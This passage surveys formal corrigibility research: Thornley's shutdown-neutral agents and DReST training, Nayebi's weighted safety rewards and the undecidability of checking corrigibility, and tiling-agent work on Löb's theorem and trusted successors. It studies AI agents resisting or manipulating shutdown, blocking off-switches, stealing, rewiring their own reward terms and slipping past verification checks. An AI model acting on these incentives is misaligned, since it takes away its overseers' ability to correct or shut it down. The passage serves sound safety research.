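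Thornley replies that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a token attempt. In his example, that attempt lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 90 to 89.99 per cent. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is.

This reply doesn't cover the coin example from the 2015 paper, where heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. Suppose the designers want long-term work and give a long run a weight of 0.99 and a short one 0.01. Just watching the toss is worth 5 for either length, so its weighted score is also 5. If the agent builds an arm that shuts it down early after tails, a long run means the coin landed on heads. Building the arm therefore scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, so the agent builds it. With equal weights, the two plans would tie.

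A neutral agent may also block its off-switch by accident. For example, it would build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button if that were the best site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. His arguments about successors are practical. Copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for.

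### Training an agent to choose at random

The training reward is called DReST, for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. It works as follows:

1. The agent goes through a series of episodes, and in each it can choose between a shorter and a longer run.
2. It earns reward for achieving its goal, such as collecting coins.
3. It earns less if it chooses a length that it has already chosen.
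4. It can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

In a simplified version with two episodes, the best performance at either length earns 1, and repeating a length halves the reward for the second episode. An agent that always chooses the longer length earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that chooses at random, with equal chances, repeats itself half the time and earns 1.75 on average, the most it can get without memory. An agent that could remember its first choice would learn to alternate instead of choosing at random, and would earn 2.

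Thornley and four co-authors tried the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents in 2025 and reported that it worked well. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, followed in 2026 with a paper on deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks choose the actions, and on language models. As Thorstad describes the deep-learning experiments, the agents move around a small grid with walls, collect coins, and can step on a button that makes the run longer. Cullen and colleagues measured two things:

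Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / E*(C | L = l)

Here L is the length of the run, C is the number of coins collected, and E* is the expected number under the best policy for that length. Neutrality is the entropy of the distribution over lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the agent only with the best policy for runs of the same length. If an agent chooses the two lengths equally often, and collects all the available coins in short runs but 6 out of 10 in long ones, its usefulness is 0.8.

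Standard reinforcement-learning agents often learn to press the button every time because doing so lets them collect more coins. Agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures.

This is evidence that the reward can teach random choice between lengths in small worlds. Neither score measures whether an agent would give something up to avoid shutdown, the behaviour Thornley's argument concerns. The training would also conflict with the theory if the agent already gave every length some probability during training. Its options there would then be same-length lotteries too, and DReST would reward it for choosing at random between options that a neutral agent should often rank. The method seems to need an agent that treats its training choices as choices between fixed lengths and later becomes less certain about length.

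### The cost of ignoring time

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because they will either be jailed or not, and in both cases they would rather have kept the money. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10, an agent that always extends the run gets 10 coins, while a neutral agent that extends it half the time averages 5.5. Both score full Usefulness because each collects every coin available in the time it has. If the long run yielded 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5 and still score full Usefulness. Thorstad argues that agents often should prefer longer runs because they can do more good in them. He calls the loss from neutrality a high safety tax, and doubts that designers should accept it before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious danger.

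Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins captures better. Thornley's theory offers a further reply, since he doesn't expect deployed agents to toss a coin between lengths. But ignoring the probabilities can cost even more, as he shows with an example of his own:

| Option | Earned at once | Chance of shutdown at the next step | Earned later if still running | Expected total |
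|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | 99% | $100 | $3 |

The neutral agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 and $102 is more than $101. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that the agent also lets people switch it off, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing. If they lower the value of the theft to 0, the agent works instead of stealing. Designers would then have to get only POST right at the first attempt, and could correct everything else later. This answer is good for small thefts but weaker for harm that nobody can undo, since a neutral agent does not avoid actions merely because they would get it shut down.

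The agent can still protect itself from accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot hit by a car has not received the signal, so its run hasn't ended. The agent therefore still has a reason to avoid being hit.

### Safety terms with larger weights

Nayebi keeps complete preferences and changes what the agent is rewarded for. In his version of the off-switch game, the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. The assistant can send a message, and it can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Its reward has five terms:

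1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well it could achieve various other goals.
5. *The task*: a score between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety. Suppose B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the assistant waits, it scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. If it doesn't wait, it scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and minimises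 its impact, and then does the task as well as it can.

The proof holds no matter how little the human knows or how often they make mistakes. In the earlier off-switch games, limited knowledge or mistakes could make a robot stop deferring. In this game, the human's decision takes effect automatically, so the assistant cannot resist once the human says no. The assistant also has to ask before every action, which could make it slow to use.

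Waiting for human approval also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human always approves, a corrigible assistant takes the action even though shutting down would be less harmful. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi follows Carey and Everitt in assuming that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is acceptable.

### Errors in learning and planning

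A real agent would have to learn these rewards and might plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. ε_plan is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned reward. The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example they are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the bracket with the margins comes to about 11. If the errors in the other bracket add up to 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 11 per cent. Larger safety weights would widen the margins but also magnify any errors in the learned safety terms.

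The abstract describes learning each term to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. An agent with a tiny average error can still badly misjudge a rare situation, and an agent that searches for high rewards may seek that situation out.

The guarantee weakens quickly over many rounds. The safety margins have to exceed anything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now. Nayebi calculates that this is possible for discount factors below 1/3 at best. His inequalities seem to require a factor below 1/9, because the low-impact margin can't exceed the fourth weight and the total reward at stake includes four weights at least that large. A reward one step later would then count for less than a ninth of an immediate one. For more patient agents, he suggests clipping the rewards, but he doesn't prove that this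 preserves the gaps between the weights.

The bound on failure also grows with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 1/3, the bound after ten rounds is almost 30,000 times the single-round error, and a lower factor makes it larger. The model assumes that every new agent inherits the five terms, so successors obey the same rules, but the difficulty in 2015 was giving an agent a reason to pass such rules on.

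### What no checker can decide

Hackers might overwrite the five terms, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent afterwards. He proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. A checker that was always right could then solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result also covers checkers with access to the records of current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent.

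Nayebi also proves a positive result about checking safety over a limited number of steps. The checker runs the agent repeatedly in simulation and estimates how often it breaks a rule. He defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of breaking a rule within those steps, but the test in his proof passes any agent whose estimated rate is below one in four. An agent that breaks a rule in one run out of 100 would almost always pass, so the test can catch frequent violations but can't certify that an agent meets his definition of safe.

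The 2025 version of the paper claims to present "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". The 2026 workshop version claims a complete formal solution within the off-switch game, but says that this is not a turn-key solution for current language models. It also adds penalties for an agent that changes its own reward terms.

### Did the theorems lead to the designs?

Thornley's theorems and an early version of his proposal both date from 2024, so the dates don't show which idea came first. The two are still closely connected, because POST removes the sensitivity to small improvements that the Second Theorem depends on, and Thornley presents giving up completeness as the natural response. The condition about costly shifts and the training reward did not come from the theorems, and most of the remaining doubts concern those two.

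Nayebi says that his negative result motivated the five terms, but the link is weaker than this suggests. The main parts come from earlier work, including the off-switch game and a 2020 method for limiting an agent's impact. The design also keeps a single reward, which is a premise of the negative result. The positive theorems hold in a game that has no rewiring action. If the game included a rewiring action that gave more than twice the highest possible value of the sum at every later step, an agent maximising the sum would have the same reason to rewire itself as any other agent.

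## Why can an agent not simply trust a copy of itself?

Desideratum 4 of the 2015 paper requires an agent to have a reason to build successors that obey shutdown commands. That reason is of little use if the agent can't establish how a successor will behave. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on this problem two years earlier in the MIRI draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to the repeating pattern formed when each agent approves a successor much like itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust between such agents as the ability to prove that any conclusion a later agent reaches will be true.

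### Approving a successor

Suppose the depot program's goal is now to get every parcel delivered, and it takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action achieves this goal. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that covers arithmetic and the workings of the depot. The program could write a new version of itself, with the same theory and rule, to run the depot tomorrow.

If the old program could check its successor by predicting its every action, the successor would be hardly smarter than the old program, and there would be little point in building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let the old program reason about its successor's actions only in general terms. They call this restriction the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, the old program may verify that the successor moves its motors only after finding a valid proof.

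Write D(b) for "action b gets every parcel delivered" and □φ for "T proves φ". The program's argument for approving the new version would go like this:

1. If the successor takes action b, then □D(b). T can prove this from the successor's code.
2. For every action b, if □D(b), then D(b).
3. So if the successor takes action b, then D(b).

The program needs line 3. T cannot prove line 2, even though line 2 states only that T's proofs about actions are correct.

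T proves that if the agent burns the parcels, they don't get delivered. For this action, line 2 therefore amounts to the claim that T never proves that burned parcels do get delivered. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if T proved that there is even one statement it never proves, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

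### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends this to every statement, including statements about actions whose effects T does not decide. If T proves □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), then T already proves φ. So T can prove line 2 for an action only if it already proves, without the successor's help, that the action gets the parcels delivered. If T proved line 2 for all actions, it would also prove that burning the parcels gets them delivered, and it would be inconsistent.

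The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences guarantees that there is such a sentence. The proof also needs three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it.
- (b) T can prove that its theorems combine in the usual way: if it proves x → y and also proves x, then it proves y.
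- (c) T can prove fact (a) about itself.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L states.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
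9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ states that T is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's.

The program can still act on its own proofs. When it finds a proof of D(b), it takes action b, without needing a proof that T is reliable. But it has no way to endorse proofs it hasn't seen. Redefining trust, on the grounds that a sound reasoner should be able to trust itself, wouldn't solve this problem. Under its rule, the program hands over the depot only if T proves line 3, and a new definition of trust doesn't supply that proof.

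### Weaker successors

The program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with additional axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. A program that uses T+1 can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T, so it can approve that successor. In the same way, a program that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1, and so on.

Each generation loses a level. A program that starts with T+5 can have a successor with T+4, which can have one with T+3, and after five generations the theory is T, which can't justify trusting another program that uses T. An infinitely high starting level doesn't help. A program whose theory justifies trusting every T+n must still choose a particular n for its successor, perhaps a million, and each later generation again loses a level.

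A program that has to give its successor a weaker theory also makes it worse at mathematics, because the successor can prove fewer theorems with each level lost. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this separately for hydras of height 1, height 2 and so on. But it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights, while the theory one level up can.

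### Two ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an arrangement in which each program's successor doesn't need a weaker theory. They considered an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each with axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. A program using T₀ could build one using T₁, and no program would have to trust its own theory. The simplest form of this arrangement is inconsistent. The theories all have the same structure, so adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, and its axioms state that whatever T₁ proves is true, so it can prove that whatever T₀ proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

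The repair adds a condition to the axioms. T_n now trusts T_{n+1} only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than arithmetic. A calculation can check this for any particular n, so every theory in the row can prove its own condition and trust the next theory. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. Without that general statement, T₀ can't shift all the indices at once, and the row is consistent.

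T₀ proves that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would apply and T₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZF is inconsistent. A program using T₀ would trust its successors, but it would also hold a mathematical belief that its designers think is false.

The other workaround, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory for every generation. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and this axiom: if κ is positive and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose tomorrow's program acts only on proofs that the depot will be safe for κ days. If κ is positive, today's program can conclude that the depot will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today gives the κ days of safety that today's program has to prove.

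The theory can be shown to be consistent by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axiom never applies, so it can do no harm. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is some number n. Everything the theory proves is then also true when κ is n, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1, so the axioms are true for that value too. They are therefore true for every value of κ. This lets the designers conclude that the depot will be safe for as many days as they like, although the program itself can't reach that conclusion.

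This only works if the agent's goal is for the world to be safe for at least κ steps, as *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out. Such an agent allows for the possibility that its theory fails after step κ, but this doesn't affect its decisions because its goal doesn't cover anything later. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a real agent. Designers who want something protected indefinitely would have to accept an agent whose goal ignores everything after an unspecified date.

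In the abstract of their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but that this only partly addresses the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. They describe their extension to probabilities and expected utility as very crude. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares describes work with Benja Fallenstein showing that some proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove certain basic properties. He then shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are such environments.

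Löb's theorem is a proven result about formal theories, and it rules out one natural rule for approving successors. The Löbian obstacle is therefore not a general impossibility theorem about self-trust. Both workarounds change the rule or the theory, and it remains open whether a sensible agent would have the beliefs and goals they require.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In one thought experiment, a different agent acts on each day of an endless series. Each agent can press a button, and achieves its goal if it or any later agent does. The agents all follow the same rule, which is to press the button unless they can prove that a later agent will.

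Suppose each agent also trusts the next agent's proofs. Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or leave it alone. If Tuesday's agent leaves it alone, it must have proved that someone will press the button later, and since its proofs are correct, someone will. Monday's agent concludes that someone will press the button after Monday in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

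Every agent in the series has proved something false. Each relies on its successor to get the button pressed, but the argument never shows that any agent presses it. If the series had a last day, that day's agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. A countdown of theories has the same effect. Once the level has fallen to T, the agent can no longer prove that its successor's proofs are correct. This loss of trust made weaker successors unattractive, but here it stops the agent from using the argument, so the agent presses the button itself.

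The paradox explains why the repaired row of theories had to contain a false belief. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about any endless row of theories that extend Peano arithmetic and each prove the next one sound. All of these theories have only nonstandard models, meaning their axioms can be true only in a number system with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Such a system can contain a proof of a contradiction in ZF that no ordinary number encodes, or a day on which someone presses the button but which no ordinary count of days reaches. Another choice of condition might replace the false belief about ZF with a different one, but some false belief would remain. Agents that used the repaired row would also put off pressing the button forever, since each of them trusts the next in the way the paradox requires.

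*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the flaw to this sequence of systems, each of which treats the next as sound. It also restates the problem for agents that, instead of using formal proofs, consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Replacing logic with another method of self-reference doesn't automatically remove the problem.

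### The chocolate model

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a forum post by a user called cousin_it, reduces the problem to a program that must decide either whether to take some chocolate or whether to accept another program as its successor, given that program's source code. A program is a winner if it takes the chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Any other program is a loser. For simplicity, the program can instantly find out whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement.

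Three simple programs all take the chocolate but differ in the successors they accept:

- *None.* This program wins, but it can never be improved.
- *Only exact copies.* This also wins, but it would refuse a copy with a single harmless change to the code.
- *Any program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.* This wins because Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, but it refuses a copy of itself.

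The Löbian obstacle also explains why the program refuses its copy. To accept a copy, the program would need to prove that it is a winner itself, and therefore that every program that is provably a winner really is one. For a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to proving that Peano arithmetic never proves a falsehood about it, which runs into the same difficulty as burning the parcels.

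A natural repair is for program X to accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves the conditional "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because the conditional is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program. By the definition of a winner, if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner. Since X accepts Y exactly when the conditional is provable, Peano arithmetic can prove that if the conditional is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves the conditional itself, so X accepts Y whatever Y does.

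The 2013 draft describes a similar failure, in which an action passes a test if it is safe or if T proves that it passes. From this definition, T can prove that if an action provably passes, then it passes. Löb's theorem therefore implies that every action passes.

The 2017 post avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts. X therefore can't lose in two steps, and neither can its successors. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

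This program still accepts itself, but it no longer accepts everything. If X accepts Y, X's safety for ten steps guarantees Y's safety for only nine. The rule requires Y to be safe for ten, and the missing step blocks the argument from Löb's theorem.

### Payor's change

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor describes another way to restore self-trust in this model. He starts from the program that accepts any provable winner. He thinks the problem is that it looks for a single proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are reliable. He suggests proving instead that whenever a new successor appears, there will be a proof at that time that it is safe.

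This requires a new standard, which can be called good*. A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y it accepts, T proves that Y is good*. Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof of two things:

1. It takes the chocolate, which is true by construction.
2. For every Y, if it accepts Y, then □(Y is good*).

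But "it accepts Y" means □(Y is good*), so the second condition is that □(Y is good*) implies □(Y is good*). T proves this immediately, and the program accepts its copy. Under the old standard, T had to get from "Y is provably good" to "Y is good", which Löb's theorem blocks.

The definition of good* refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, and logicians have a standard way to construct such definitions. A commenter worried that the construction might have many solutions, so that a program would trust exact copies of itself but not programs built on a different solution. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all solutions are provably equivalent.

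If T proves only true statements, then all of a good* program's successors take the chocolate. The program's successor is provably good*, so it is good* and takes the chocolate, and the same argument applies to the next one. This argument assumes that T is sound, which T can't prove about itself, so the designers have to supply that assumption from outside. The program no longer needs the assumption because it now approves successors by a weaker standard. Each successor must come with a proof that it is good*, but the program doesn't have to show that the proof is reliable.

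Payor's standard resembles the draft's failed test for actions, except that the draft's test accepted a proof of passing in place of safety. A good* program must take the chocolate itself as well as have provably good* successors, so a proof about its successors can't replace its own action. This also limits what we can learn from the model about procrastination, where any agent can leave pressing the button to a later one. If the standard were "press the button or have a provably good successor", Löb's theorem would again let every agent pass without anyone pressing it.

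The new program accepts the old program and every successor that the old one accepted, but it refuses some harmless programs. One of these accepts Y after finding a proof that "Y is good*" is provable, without looking for a proof of the statement itself. Anyone who trusts T would be happy with that, but T can't prove that every statement it proves to be provable actually has a proof. Payor's program still can't trust T in general.

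Payor calls the result brittle and specific to the problem. It works because the successor also searches for proofs, so he could add a layer of provability at the right point. He would rather have a theory from which this adjustment followed naturally. He credits a user called Giles with stating the idea 13 years earlier, before the 2013 draft.

Another commenter asked whether near-certainty would be enough. If the chance that a successor refuses chocolate is at most 1 in 1,000 in the first generation and halves with each later one, the chance of any refusal stays below 2 in 1,000. Payor agreed that a high probability may well be the right standard in a realistic setting, but an agent that relied on probabilities would need a reason to trust them. The best candidate he knew of was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, though its guarantees of self-trust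 hold only in the long run.

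## What came of the tiling-agents problem?

Payor's repair appeared twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. In the meantime, some researchers worked on self-trust and Löb's theorem in proof-checking software, game theory and a theory of probability for mathematics. Others took an older design for a self-improving machine, dropped its proof requirement, and built AI systems that test changes to their own code.

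### Trusting proofs in the same logic

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The system could require a proof that each new version is safe and block any change to the part that checks proofs. Its designers would then have to verify the checker only once. If new versions may change the checker too, the system and every later version must be able to infer that a new version is safe from the fact that it has been proved safe.

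Fallenstein and Kumar worked with HOL4, a program that checks proofs in a formal system called higher-order logic. Kumar and others had already described this logic inside itself, which gives an outer logic and an inner copy. They had also shown that every statement provable in the inner copy is true in all its models, the mathematical structures that fit its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds one particular model, in which each inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. In the outer logic, one can then infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable in the inner copy.

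This step needs an extra assumption because of Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach it. Set theorists often study this assumption, but proofs in the inner copy can't use it. The outer logic has to assume *n* + 1 such cardinals to show that proofs assuming *n* of them can be trusted. Each generation therefore loses a level, as in the countdown from T+5.

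Their remedy works like the symbol κ in the 2013 draft. Before installing a new version, the system requires a proof that, for every number *t*, the version and its successors will behave safely for *t* updates if there are *t* nested cardinals. Suppose the first version has to be safe for three updates, so its successor has to be safe for two. If there are three nested cardinals, the first version can trust the successor's proof, which assumes only two. Each update reduces both the number of cardinals and the number of remaining updates by one, so every version can use the same rule. Guaranteeing safety for every number of updates requires cardinals nested to every finite depth. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists also use, is enough for that.

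The tiling problem led directly to this result, and the technique came from a MIRI report on Vingean reflection by Fallenstein and Soares. Much of the logic was older. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman had studied sequences of theories in which each one proves that the earlier ones are consistent. A theorem prover called Milawa already let users replace its proof checker if they proved that the new one accepted nothing the old one couldn't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to allow stronger replacements too. Their software, about 1,800 lines of code, proves the principle a self-replacing system would need, but they left building such a system to future work.

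### Cooperation between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but whatever the other does, each does better by defecting. The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes IsMeBot, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program, even one that differs only by an extra comment. The chocolate-taking program that accepted only exact copies had the same weakness.

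Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a more robust kind of cooperation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot might seem stuck, each waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate. Write P for "FairBot cooperates with its copy":

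1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The theory can establish this from FairBot's code, so it proves □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P.
3. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The depot program's theory couldn't prove the corresponding statement about parcels, but FairBot's theory can prove the one about cooperation, because a proof that FairBot will cooperate causes it to cooperate. If the theory proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it to do better than mutual cooperation.

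The original FairBot's choice depends on whether a proof of any length exists. In the 2016 paper, Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem and the cooperation result to programs with limited resources. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Barasz and colleagues developed their result at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. The tiling draft also came from MIRI that year and involves the same theorem, but the tiling problem doesn't seem to have led to their result. Their question belongs to game theory, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites related papers from as early as 1984.

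### Prices for unproved statements

Someone who knows exactly how a computer calculates the digits of π may still not know whether the 87,653rd digit is even. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

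"Logical Induction" treats an algorithm's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. A slow process keeps producing theorems while traders buy and sell shares. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

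Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every large *n*. A trader could sell these shares for 20 cents each and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. The profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to bring the price close to 10 cents.

If shares paid out only when someone proved a statement, the prices would measure provability, not truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the algorithm avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, once there is a proof that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total. So statements that nobody can ever prove can still have probabilities above zero.

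The same market gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90 per cent, is about 90 per cent or more. If the market's prices regularly broke this rule, a trader could buy the shares now and sell them for more later.

Löb's theorem prevents a proof-based agent from trusting its later conclusions in this way. The inductor can defer to conclusions it hasn't yet reached because it doesn't treat them as certain to be true. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning process.

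But self-trust and most of the inductor's other properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Until then, the inductor may be badly wrong. It also wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction is less closely linked to tiling than Fallenstein and Kumar's result is. Garrabrant and colleagues, who all worked at MIRI, present it as a partial solution to a problem about mathematical uncertainty that dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Self-trust is one of many properties they derive from the trading criterion.

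### An agent that chooses its whole policy

Demski and colleagues returned to the tiling problem in 2025. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. The definition relies on comparing expected utilities and doesn't require a proof that the later self will succeed.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After seeing heads, an agent that updates on the result refuses to pay, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

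Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin would land, so it pays. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, all at once.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one numbered assumption, Policy Fairness, which means a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. Suppose the depot program could either rewrite itself tonight to sort fragile parcels first tomorrow, or leave its code alone and choose a policy of sorting them first. Both plans lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

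The word "strictly" allows for ties, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. Policy Fairness also leaves out one of the main practical reasons for self-modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) mentions changes that reduce computing time while keeping behaviour essentially the same, which have no value under Policy Fairness.

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem either, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation doesn't need to trust a later decision, and no powerful agent could plan this way in practice. They turned to UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately.

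UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it chooses red again, even though choosing green twice would have been better. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself to choose green.

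The main theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out problems of this kind with five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification fixes exactly one other response and can't force further self-modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to self-modify and then responding that way anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever choice turns out best" at least as highly as if it knew which choice that was |
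| Action Coordination | The choice that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know which action the rule will select |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modification and applies the assumptions one at a time to show that some action without self-modification is worth at least as much. The agent can trust its later choices without predicting them, as the Vingean principle requires.

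The proof relies on something close to logical omniscience (knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs), although this isn't one of its numbered assumptions. The agent's probabilities must be coherent and must accurately describe its own expectations. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

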